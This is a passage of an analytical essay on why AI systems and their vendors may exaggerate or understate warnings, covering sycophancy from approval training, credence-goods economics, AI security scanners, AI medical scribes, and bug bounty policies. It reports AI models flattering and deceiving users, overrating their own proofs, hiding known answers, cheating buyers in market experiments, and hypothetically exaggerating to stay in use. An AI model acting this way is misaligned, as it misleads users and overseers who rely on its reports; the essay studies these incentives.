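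This result makes systematic exaggeration harder to test for. A model could overstate illnesses to anxious users, who approve of alarm, and understate them to everyone else. Its average error might then be near zero even though training on approval had distorted most of its answers. Williams and colleagues did not test this. Their users were simulations designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training could produce but does not measure how often it happens in practice.

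### When approval rewards comfort

The clearest case from a widely used product involved flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and began withdrawing it three days later because it made the model too agreeable. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery.

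The account gives no measurements, and several changes happened at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of user ratings. But it does show that training on approval can make a widely used model less likely to tell people unwelcome truths. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement on the same episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them rewarded harmful answers, as in the therapy experiment, that would be ten million people.

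OpenAI wrote that the update flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. A person already convinced that a headache is a brain tumour may approve of an answer that treats the fear as justified. In such cases the user is rewarding agreement, so whether the answer is alarming depends on what the user already believes.

Models also tend to grade their own work leniently. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that the model scored higher for admitting a fault than for denying it. A completely wrong proof earned up to 0.24 points if the model assessed it accurately and nothing if the model claimed it was complete.

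These results suggest when raters are likely to favour alarm and when they are likely to favour reassurance. Suppose a model reviews a program that resizes photographs. A security consultant who asked for a list of security holes will probably rate a long list highly, particularly if checking each entry would take an hour. The programmer, who hopes to release on Friday, may give a better rating to a review that finds nothing serious. The model could learn to exaggerate from the consultant's ratings and to reassure from the programmer's.

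The effect of approval training also depends on which errors the rater can see. The contractors who had planted a bug knew at once if a critique missed it but had to investigate every other claim, so a missed bug was easier to notice than an invented one. The users who wanted a ticket could not see the error message, so they would not discover a false claim of success until they tried to travel. Approval training is likely to increase whichever error the rater finds harder to detect, unless the rater strongly prefers the other one. OpenAI's instruction to penalise fake problems, and its choice of a code reviewer that reports few problems, show that a developer can correct for this.

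### Exaggerating on purpose

A model that training has made prone to alarm writes alarming reports because similar text earned high ratings. It need not have a different estimate of the danger from the one it reports, or any information about what the report will lead to. To exaggerate deliberately in order to stay in use, a model would have to estimate the danger as lower than it reports, predict that an alarming report makes its continued use more likely, and overstate the danger because of that prediction.

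There is some evidence that the first condition can occur. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, one model learned to give a false answer on logic puzzles because that answer earned more reward. A simple statistical readout of its internal activity, fitted before training, still identified the true answer, so the model had kept information that its answers contradicted. But the false answer corresponded to calling a buggy program correct, which is closer to reassurance than to alarm, and the setup did not involve the model's continued use.

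Williams and colleagues looked at the reasoning that their trained models wrote before answering. Some of it described manipulating or deceiving users, usually with the claim that this was for the user's own good. The researchers considered this evidence inconclusive because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer.

A more direct test would give a model the same code twice with different instructions. One version would say that the customer keeps only scanners that find serious flaws, and the other that the customer keeps only scanners that raise few alarms. A separate request would ask the model to estimate each flaw's severity with nothing at stake. A model that tends to exaggerate regardless of the incentive would overstate the flaws in both versions, whereas one that exaggerates to stay in use would overstate them in the first and report less in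 the second. A model might also change its reports this way to match the customer's stated preference, so researchers could vary whether the decision affects that model or a competitor's.

None of the training experiments above, including those from 2026, shows a model exaggerating in order to stay in use, and none was designed to detect this. They also don't show whether developers have seen it in their own tests, which developers would normally describe in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. A product can become alarmist even if the model has no such aim. If a company keeps whichever version retains the most customers, and an alarmist version retains the most, the company will keep that version.

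## When the seller of the warning gains from it

An alarmist product loses its customers once they notice that its warnings are exaggerated. They are least likely to notice when the product is a credence good, one whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Car repair is the standard example. If a garage replaces an engine that only needed oil, the car runs again and the driver has no reason to complain.

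*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways the seller of a credence good can cheat. Overtreatment means doing a large repair when a small one would be enough. Overcharging means doing the small repair and billing for the large one. Undertreatment means doing the small repair when the customer needed the large one. The seller overstates the problem in the first two cases and understates it in the third, so a profit motive alone doesn't determine whether a diagnosis will be too alarming.

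Some of the evidence they cite suggests that buyers are right to worry. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. Doctors may differ from their patients in health or willingness to have surgery, but they are also the patients best able to question a diagnosis.

### When honesty pays as well as cheating

Suppose a small repair costs a garage $2 and a large one $6. A working car is worth $10 to its owner, and half of all customers need the large repair. Customers can see which repair the garage did, but not which one the car needed.

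| Price of small / large repair | Profit on small / large repair | What the garage does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 / $7 | $1 / $1 | The repair the car needs | $5 |
| $3 / $9 | $1 / $3 | Always the large repair | $1 |
| $3 / $6 | $1 / $0 | Always the small repair | $2 |

The garage has no reason to misdiagnose the car when it earns the same profit on both repairs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can lead to prices that make the two profits equal, because customers who know the garage's costs can work out from the price list what it will do. They concede that it is a strong assumption that customers know those costs.

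Equal profits don't protect customers who cannot see the work. At prices of $3 and $7, the garage could do the small repair for everyone, bill $7 and earn $5 each time. Liability would prevent it from doing too little, because it would have to get the car running. It could still bill every customer for the large repair, but customers would expect this and compare garages by what they charge for the large repair. Competition then leads to a single price for any repair. At $5, the garage would earn $1 on average and could not raise the bill by exaggerating the fault.

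Second opinions also help if they are cheap. In this example, once another diagnosis costs less than $2, some garages can specialise in small repairs. They gain nothing by inventing a large fault, because the customer would go elsewhere for the large repair. A dominant garage with varied customers is harder to restrain. It may skip the honest diagnosis for customers who are most likely to need the large repair and offer them a discount on that repair instead.

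Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment, as many countries do by stopping doctors from profiting on the medicines they prescribe. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, find that the best outcome is always achievable in their model if the customer hires one agent to diagnose and another to treat. But separation works only if the diagnostician's pay doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Curl's bounty hunters sold no repairs, but many still reported nonexistent problems because curl paid them for finding problems.

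### What the price of a scan rewards

A company that buys a security scan is in much the same position as the driver. It can count the flaws the scanner reported and see the changes it made, but checking whether the program needed those changes takes an expert's time. The vendor's pricing affects which errors are profitable.

Suppose a vendor spends $4 for every million tokens its model processes. A full scan takes 20 million tokens, and checking and repairing each reported flaw takes another million. The program has five real flaws. The table compares the vendor's profit when it charges $10 per million tokens with its profit when it charges a flat fee of $300.

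| What the scanner does | Tokens | Profit, charging by token | Profit, flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan, repairs 5 real flaws | 25 million | $150 | $200 |
| Full scan, repairs 5 real and 20 invented flaws | 45 million | $270 | $120 |
| Half a scan, repairs 2 real flaws | 12 million | $72 | $252 |

A vendor that charges by the token earns more when its AI system invents findings. Under a flat fee, invented findings cost the vendor money, but it keeps more of the fee if the scan is shallow. The vendor could remove both incentives by charging $10 per million tokens for a full scan and only its own cost, $4, for repairs. This would work only if customers could check that the scan was complete. Charging per scan creates similar incentives to a flat fee, unless an alarming result persuades the customer to order another scan.

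The model receives none of this money, so pricing can influence its reports only through the company's decisions, such as which model to use, how confident the model must be before reporting a problem, and how much checking it does. If a vendor buys tokens from another company and charges its own customers a subscription, extra findings would increase the token seller's earnings and reduce those of the vendor, which sets the reporting threshold.

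A dashboard that counts findings can encourage exaggeration however the scanner is priced. During a free trial, a buyer who sees 40 findings from one scanner and 12 from another may conclude that the first is more thorough. Checking all 52 findings would make the comparison informative, but a buyer who could do that quickly would have less need for a scanner.

Some products combine diagnosis and repair. Claude Security, which Anthropic released for business customers in 2026, scans a company's code and can propose fixes. According to Anthropic, customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. That figure doesn't show how many of the repairs were necessary. Combining the two also has an advantage, since maintainers complain about reports that leave all the fixing to them.

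### Language models as sellers

Two sets of experiments put language models in the position of the garage. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the costs and values in the example above, with four sellers competing for four buyers. Buyers could also stay out of the market and keep $1.60. In the first experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role. Sellers set their prices, learned what each buyer needed, and then chose what treatment to provide and what to bill.

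When Erlei told the sellers to maximise their own earnings and no rule constrained them, they always did the small repair and billed for the large one. They also strongly tended to cheat when given no objective. They were mostly honest when told to care about fairness or about the combined earnings of buyer and seller. But the buyers did not know what the sellers had been told, and none bought anything unless sellers were liable for solving the problem.

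Human sellers were more honest in the same game. Between 15% and 20% overcharged, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one buyer in some way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because its prompt included instructions to play a participant and find a strategy, which may have encouraged it to treat the task as a game to win.

One result contradicts the theory that equal profits lead to honesty. In a version of the market where buyers could see which repair they received, Erlei gave Claude data from the human markets and told it to maximise the seller's earnings. Claude charged $4 and $8 for the two repairs, which gave it a $2 profit on either one, but it still did the small repair for everyone. So removing the reward for a wrong diagnosis may not be enough to make a model diagnose correctly.

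Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. The table shows which sellers human buyers chose in the version without liability or visible repairs.

| Seller | Objective hidden | Objective disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, maximising the seller's earnings | 53% | 11% |
| Claude, maximising joint earnings | 20% | 58% |

Disclosure raised the market's total earnings from 52% to 74% of the possible maximum. The self-interested sellers had attracted buyers with low prices, and lost them once buyers knew the model's objective. When every model had the self-interested objective, disclosure reduced the share of buyers who approached any seller from 70% to 56%. In both versions, the disclosed objective was real. A software vendor could advertise a model that serves the customer but give it different instructions, so disclosure would need an outside check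 to have the same effect.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the AI-only markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added a 16-round version. Sellers with no stated objective, and those told to maximise their own earnings, again undertreated buyers almost every time, so they hardly ever overtreated anyone.

Sellers told to care only about fairness overtreated substantially. At prices of $4 for a small repair and $8 for a large one, an honest small repair leaves the buyer with $6 and the seller with $2. A needless large repair leaves each with $2, which is equal but wastes $4. A well-meant instruction can therefore produce more overtreatment than an instruction to make money.

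Reputation did not reliably protect buyers. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, sellers with no stated objective cheated slightly less, and the four buyers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds instead of $103. With self-interested sellers, however, the buyers' total fell from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have had by staying out. The buyers looked mainly for low prices and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them.

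These experiments show that instructions and payoffs can make a model cheat, but they provide little evidence about exaggerated reports. The sellers never wrote a diagnosis or tried to persuade anyone that a problem was serious. Most of the cheating was doing too little work, because the game rewarded it. A scanner paid by the token has the opposite incentive. A test of overstatement would have to make the larger repair more profitable and ask the model to explain its diagnosis to the buyer.

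### Fuller medical notes and higher bills

Some field evidence comes from American health care, where the price of a visit depends partly on how it is described. AI scribes draft the medical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. US doctors bill outpatient visits at levels that reflect their complexity, and according to Digital Health Insights, a more detailed note can move a visit from level 3 to level 5 even if the care was the same.

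Bills have risen at hospitals that use these tools. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems and found a shift toward higher visit levels between 2018 and 2024 for both new and returning patients, though the size of the shift varied by system. Medwave (2026), a medical billing firm, summarises two later studies. One attributed about $22 million in extra spending on maternity claims to the tools, and the other projected up to $2.3 billion in additional health care costs.

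Payers and providers seem to agree that scribes affect billing. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, health plans and providers all say privately that scribes increase billing intensity. In a PwC survey described by Digital Health Insights, nearly 70% of actuaries ranked AI documentation and coding tools among the top three cost drivers.

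Estimates of the gain per doctor differ widely. mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* describes a study of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic medical centres that found a gain of about $2,000 a year. Advisory Board mentions a study at the University of California, San Francisco, that put it at roughly $3,000. According to HLTH (2026), one vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in "recovered revenue" per clinician, four to six times the estimates from the two studies. The products and patients may differ, but the advertisement shows that at least one vendor sells its scribe partly as a way to bill more.

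Some of the extra income comes from additional visits, not from how doctors describe illnesses. The doctors in the five-centre study also saw slightly more patients each week. Bills were also rising before AI scribes existed. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* cites a federal finding that the number of Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019.

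The main rival explanation is that doctors used to bill too little. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* describes how they often write notes hours after an appointment and forget part of what they discussed. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, suggests in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that some also chose low billing levels for fear of breaking the law against false claims. A scribe that records everything and follows the billing rules would then raise bills by making them accurate. Trilliant considers this the likelier cause, and Oakes says in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the increase may reflect better documentation rather than deliberate overbilling.

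Billing data alone cannot show whether a scribe is correcting underbilling or causing overbilling. Suppose independent experts would place 50 of 100 visits at level 4 or higher, but doctors working from memory billed only 40 at those levels. If a scribe raises the number to 48, every change could be a correction, but if it raises the number to 60, at least ten visits are overbilled. An insurer can see the number billed before and after the scribe was introduced, but not the experts' figure of 50 needed to judge the increase.

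To find that number, experts would have to review a random sample of recorded visits, including those billed at low levels. They would need to check the recordings as well as the notes, because the scribe wrote the notes, and a note can support a high billing level by making a passing remark look like a diagnosis. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on spending is uncertain.

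Some products have a one-sided design that could inflate bills even if no one intends it. HLTH describes software that searches a patient's chart for billable diagnoses that the doctor mentioned but never listed. If 95% of its suggestions are correct, the other 5% still add conditions that the patient doesn't have. Unless the software also looks for listed diagnoses that the chart doesn't support, its errors can only make patients seem sicker.

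Insurers also have an interest in calling the higher bills exaggerated. HCC Buddy reports that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the records clearly supported them. If the scribes are mostly correcting old omissions, these reductions make accurate bills wrong.

Dentistry is closer to the garage example, since the dentist who reads an X-ray usually also fills the tooth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say dental patients can generally tell what treatment they received, so the main risk is needless treatment rather than billing for work nobody did. Software that marks possible decay on X-rays could raise or lower that risk, depending on how the dentist uses it.

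Suppose the software marks ten doubtful spots on a patient's X-rays, of which three need filling and seven only need watching. If a dentist earns $100 on a filling and $10 on a later check, filling all ten earns $1,000 and treating them correctly earns $370. A coloured outline on the image may persuade the patient, but it adds no evidence beyond the software's judgment. If a vendor advertised how many more patients accept treatment when dentists use the software, that number would rise with needless fillings as well as needed ones. Sending an X-ray to another dentist costs much less than towing a car to a second garage, so the patient can get a second opinion more easily than the driver can.

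### The dispute over Anthropic's totals

AI companies can also gain from warnings they give away. Anthropic did not charge open-source projects for what its Mythos model found, but finding many serious flaws makes the model look powerful to paying customers. When the company announced Mythos in April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities rested on only 198 manual reviews. A random sample of that size would be enough, but the reports had already passed through several filters.

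In a short June post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he offered no comparison to support that.

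Anthropic had given reasons for both the secrecy and the shortage of patches. Security researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw so that attackers cannot use it before users have a fix. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed, and most of the 90 days remained. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. These reasons are plausible, and a low number of patches is not evidence that the flaws were invented. But the secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check the totals when those figures were attracting the most attention.

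Anthropic qualified its claims in some places but not in others. In its May update, it wrote that Mythos had found what the model "estimates" are 6,202 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source software, and it reported how many of these had been checked and confirmed by reviewers. It also disclosed that it had sent maintainers 1,129 bugs without prior review, at their request. But the update opens with the unqualified claim that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities. Readers who saw only that sentence would not know how much of the total was the model's own estimate.

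In the update, Anthropic also projects that the existing findings will yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. It applied the confirmation rate from the reviewed findings, about 62%, to all 6,202. If reviewers confirmed only 40% of the 4,450 they had not yet checked, the total would be about 2,900. The 40% rate is hypothetical, but Help Net Security reports a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the reviewed findings were probably not a random selection.

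By Echo's count, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 findings. Echo also compared Mythos's severity ratings for 27 flaws listed in the CVE catalogue with independent scores and the maintainers' assessments. Mythos had rated 13 too high and one too low, and only one of its eight critical ratings was upheld. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, for example, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The 27 flaws are a small and unrepresentative group, and Echo counted 281 scanned projects, while Anthropic reported more than 1,000.

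Later counts left much of the dispute open. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the project began. By then the company claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
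| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

More findings were withdrawn than fixed, so Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. The comparison doesn't refute that claim, because withdrawing a report can take much less time than fixing a flaw. The 245 withdrawn findings are also 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% error rate that the claim implies. That share could still rise if maintainers reject many of the 2,096 open reports.

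Two other observations are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, more than twice the number in the company's own ledger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they have reasons to prefer low ratings, so the correct share may lie between the two.

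The critics also have products to sell. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first and so benefits if people distrust a model's own ratings. The evidence supports a narrower charge than "sales pitch" or "fishy". Anthropic labelled most of its detailed figures as estimates but not its most prominent total, and outsiders had checked too small a share of the findings to support that total.

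### How far competition limits false alarms

A scanner that raises too many false alarms can lose its customers. Suppose a company spends $50 to check each finding and gains $300 from each real flaw it learns about. If fewer than one in six findings are real, the company saves money by switching the scanner off.

This sets a low minimum, and competition between vendors can raise it. Suppose two scanners find the same 12 real flaws, one in a list of 20 findings and the other in a list of 60. Both are worth using, but checking the first list costs $1,000 and checking the second costs $3,000. A buyer who knows this should be willing to pay up to $2,000 more for the shorter list.

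Vendors compete on keeping false alarms low. In its May update, Anthropic quotes the security company XBOW praising Mythos's "absolutely unprecedented precision" and cites Cloudflare's favourable view of the model's false positive rate. OpenAI let its code reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would not find it too noisy to use. Buyers may also be losing interest in long lists of vulnerabilities. In a July 2026 survey by Echo, reported by Help Net Security, 37% of more than 80 US security leaders said the biggest obstacle to improving their software supply chain security was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection.

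Competition works best against errors that customers discover. A developer who opens the file and finds the supposedly missing check on the next line will remember that the scanner was wrong. Customers are much less likely to notice a severity rating that is one grade too high, because most flaws, critical or minor, are never exploited. A vendor could therefore avoid invented findings, earn a reputation for precision, and still inflate its ratings.

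Automatic repair can hide the fact that a finding was invented. Suppose a scanner reports that the photograph program accepts oversized files, although an earlier line already rejects them. The scanner offers to add a second check, and the developer accepts without investigating. The program works exactly as before, and the dashboard records one more vulnerability fixed. Like the driver with a new engine, the developer has paid for a repair and cannot tell that it was unnecessary.

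This also limits what a vendor can prove by reporting how often developers act on its comments, as OpenAI did with its 52.7% figure. An accepted fix is weaker evidence that there was a problem when the tool makes fixes easier to accept.

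## How readers discount inflated reports, and what makes exaggeration costly

A customer who cannot check a single severity rating can still learn from many ratings how much the sender tends to overstate. Similarly, a maintainer who has seen dozens of "critical" reports turn out to be minor will assume the next one is probably minor too. This partly protects the maintainer, but it also leads them to discount reporters who never exaggerated.

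### Inflated labels and their discount

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who knows how serious something is and a receiver who must decide how strongly to respond. The sender wants a stronger response than the receiver would choose with the same knowledge. Lying costs can include the effort of falsifying evidence, a possible penalty or a dislike of lying, and each further step of exaggeration adds more to them than the one before. In equilibrium, almost every sender overstates, and receivers expect this and discount the claims. Receivers are not fooled on average, but senders keep exaggerating because receivers would discount an honest claim too.

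Suppose a reporter gains $100 for each level by which readers believe a flaw to be more serious, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Overstating by one level costs $50 in effort and reputation, by two levels $200 and by three $450. There are two high flaws for every critical one. If readers believed every label, it would pay to call a low flaw medium, so readers cannot believe every label. One stable outcome looks like this:

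| True severity | Label | What an informed reader concludes | What a newcomer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium | High | Medium | High |
| High | Critical | High or critical | Critical |
| Critical | Critical | High or critical | Critical |

The reporter of a medium flaw pays $50 to call it high. Calling it medium would save the $50 but lose $100, because readers would take it for an exaggerated low flaw. The reporter of a low flaw stays honest, because passing it off as medium would now require calling it high, which is two steps up and costs $200. There is no label above critical, so high and critical flaws are both reported as critical, and even informed readers can't tell which reports are most urgent.

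If overstating by one level cost more than $100, honest labels would be stable in this example. In Kartik's model, where severity varies continuously, some inflation always remains, but it shrinks as the penalty for lying grows.

Newcomers who have not learned to discount exaggerated reports fare worse than experienced readers. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models an audience in which some people believe every claim and the rest see through the exaggeration. Suppose a security vendor wants its customers to spend on average $1,000 more than a flaw warrants. If half of them are credulous, the vendor has to persuade each of those customers to overspend by $2,000. If only a tenth are credulous, the figure rises to $10,000 each. As more customers learn to discount, the claims become more extreme and the remaining believers lose more. The model puts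 no upper limit on claims, whereas a severity scale that ends at "critical" limits how far a vendor can exaggerate.

Both models assume a sender who chooses to exaggerate, which describes a bounty hunter or a vendor better than a language model. Readers can discount a language model's ratings too, but only if its errors are stable. Reviewers upheld 62% of the severe ratings in Anthropic's May audit, while curl accepted 11% of the vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner claimed. The two checks measured different things, but they suggest that a discount learned on one project could be badly wrong on another.

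### When readers stop reading

Discounting still requires someone to read the report. People who receive many false warnings start paying less attention to all warnings, including real ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Even without fatigue, false reports take up time needed to check real ones. Suppose a team can check 30 reports a week. If it receives 15 real reports and 15 false ones, it finds every real flaw. If it receives 15 real reports and 85 false ones and picks 30 at random, it finds four or five of the real flaws on average.

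Liu, Lyu and colleagues analysed bug reports and found that maintainers took fewer actions on bugs found by AI and confirmed them less often. Either fatigue or a deliberate policy of reading AI reports last would produce this pattern. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same maintainers as the number of false reports they received changed.

Shubham Shah, a security researcher who co-founded Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he could not see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that don't distinguish him from someone without credibility. Shah is in the position of the honest sender in Kartik's model. If researchers like him leave, readers have more reason to discount the reports that remain. For example, if 20 of 100 reports are valid and half of the valid ones stop coming, the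 valid share falls from 20% to 11%.

### Requiring a working demonstration

In May 2026, GitHub tightened its bug bounty rules. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks for "a working proof of concept with demonstrated security impact" and treats a report as incomplete if the submitter writes only "this could lead to…". Apple also asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and discourages lengthy descriptions written by AI tools.

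Requiring reporters to include a script that triggers the flaw makes invented findings harder to submit than real ones. A model can often write such a script for a real flaw from a prompt or two, but someone reporting an invented flaw has nothing to trigger and must either give up or fake the result.

Severity is harder to demonstrate. The OSS Scanner findings in curl came with reproducers, as Stenberg describes, but most still proved to be ordinary bugs. The patch suggested in one finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about.

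A working attack doesn't always reveal a vulnerability in a project, because each project decides where its security boundaries are. One of GitHub's examples is a malicious repository that can run commands on the computer of someone who clones it (downloads a working copy). A researcher can easily demonstrate this, but GitHub considers it the user's decision to trust the repository, so the demonstration usually doesn't reveal a vulnerability in GitHub.

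A demonstration can also mislead the person who wrote it. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a campaign in which language models searched widely used software for defects. One script seemed to show that wolfSSL, an encryption library, leaked secret information, but the script was detecting a value it had computed itself.

Apple measures severity more directly, using "Target Flags" built into its operating systems. One kind of flag gives the researcher exact addresses and values to use in an attack, and the resulting crash log shows what level of control the attack achieved. At least for the kinds of attack that have a flag, this record replaces arguments about what an attacker might do.

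As a side effect, GitHub's rule leads people to hold back real flaws they can't exploit. A researcher may find a dangerous memory error but not know how to turn it into an attack. The report would then be incomplete under the rule, even though a more skilled attacker could still use the flaw. Curl avoids part of this problem by accepting such flaws as ordinary bug reports, so a reporter who can't show an attack can still get the code fixed.

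### Limiting the number of reports

GitHub went further in July by limiting researchers without an established record on HackerOne to four initial submissions to its public programme, as *Next chapter* explains. Anyone with more than four findings now has a reason to leave out the weak ones. If their next-best finding has a 50% chance of earning $2,000, using a slot on a hopeless one gives up an expected $1,000. Someone with nothing better to send still loses almost nothing, but can send only four bad reports per account.

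The same announcement introduced fixed rewards for the public programme: $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one. GitHub wanted to end the uncertainty and extra work that came with reward ranges. But a medium flaw now earns eight times as much as a low one, so anyone reporting a flaw near the line between them has a strong reason to argue for the higher grade. Grades also affect access to the better-paid invitation-only programme, for which one critical finding counts as much as seven low ones.

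Apple limits reports from established researchers too. In June 2026 it capped the number of reports a researcher can have open and added a 30-day waiting period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Repeated AI submissions that nobody has validated can lead to a 180-day pause, and more than two pauses can lead to removal from the programme, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* also allow it to remove people for a pattern of false claims.

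The cap soon delayed a report that appears to have been valid. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, had used ChatGPT to identify more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. It reached its submission limit and could not report an attack that might give an intruder full control of a Mac. Bynario's chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple contacted the company after the Financial Times took up the story.

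Apple has since credited Pesoli with finding real flaws. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) lists one, fixed on 6 August, that could let an attacker on the network access Screen Sharing without valid credentials. Ticong connects the blocked report with a different flaw, which Apple fixed in the previous update and credited to Pesoli and two others. Apple's notices don't show which report, if either, the cap delayed.

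A cap on submissions works best when reporters know which of their findings are strongest. Suppose a company has 50 possible flaws to report, 10 of them real, and can submit five every 30 days. If it can rank them perfectly, all the real ones arrive within a month, but if it can't rank them at all, the last batch goes in after 270 days and a real flaw waits 135 days on average. Anyone else who finds the flaw in the meantime can exploit it. A faster route for reports with a working demonstration would shorten the wait while keeping the cap on other reports.

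### Assessing reports in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to submit suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Each public report starts with the tag "ASSESS", and anyone can comment. The maintainers then grade it low or medium, or tag it "NONE" if they consider it an ordinary bug. They will reconsider a grade if someone offers a convincing argument.

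Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help with assessment, fixes and advisories. He expects this to spread the work on each report among more people, not to reduce the total. Outsiders may also catch incomplete fixes sooner. Whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, researchers with AI tools search the fixes for similar mistakes, and in a public process they can do this before the release.

Public assessment should also make the confirmation rate a better measure of exaggeration, because outsiders can now compare a report with curl's verdict and object if curl dismisses a real vulnerability. They can also see which reporters keep presenting ordinary bugs as security problems.

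The rule puts curl's users at risk because attackers can read about a flaw as soon as someone submits it, while the official CVE entry appears only with the release that contains the fix, perhaps several weeks later. Stenberg accepts this for flaws he considers "not terrible". The same rule would be a poor one for a project whose medium flaws are easy to exploit, or one that takes months to publish a fix.

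The early workload was heavy enough that Stenberg spread the 45 OSS Scanner reports over several days to spare his colleagues. The team reached an initial verdict on all of them within days, though eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about it. The open process therefore handled that batch, but it is too early to know whether outsiders will do much of the work once the novelty wears off.

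### Penalising false reports

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, explicitly penalised inaccuracy. Teams built systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked on 53 challenge projects for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing power and $50,000 in credit for language models.

Under the rules published by AIxCC (2025), a proof that crashed a program was worth up to two points and a working patch up to six. The organisers multiplied the total for each challenge by

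1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A proof that failed to cause a reproducible crash counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that fixed nothing. A second working proof of the same flaw counted neither for nor against the team, so the rule didn't punish harmless duplicates.

The multiplier penalizes inaccurate submissions only mildly. The last column of the table shows the minimum probability of being true at which an eleventh submission would raise a team's expected score, assuming every accurate submission earned the same points.

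| Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Break-even chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 (90%) | 0.9999 | 0.9% |
| 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.9375 | 11% |
| 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.5904 | 7% |

A team with five accurate submissions worth two points each would have 10 × 0.9375 = 9.38 points. A sixth accurate submission would raise that to 11.49, while another false one would lower it to 9.11. The team would therefore risk 0.26 points to gain 2.11, which raises its expected score if the claim has at least an 11% chance of being true. The break-even chance is lower for the team with two accurate submissions because it has fewer points to lose.

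A team could therefore be wrong half the time and still keep 94% of its points. The rule is severe only at very low accuracy. At 5%, roughly the share of curl's bug bounty reports that were confirmed in 2025, a team would keep 19%. The organisers wanted to discourage brute-force guessing. They could be lenient with other mistakes because automatic tests checked every proof, so a false claim earned nothing and took up no maintainer's time.

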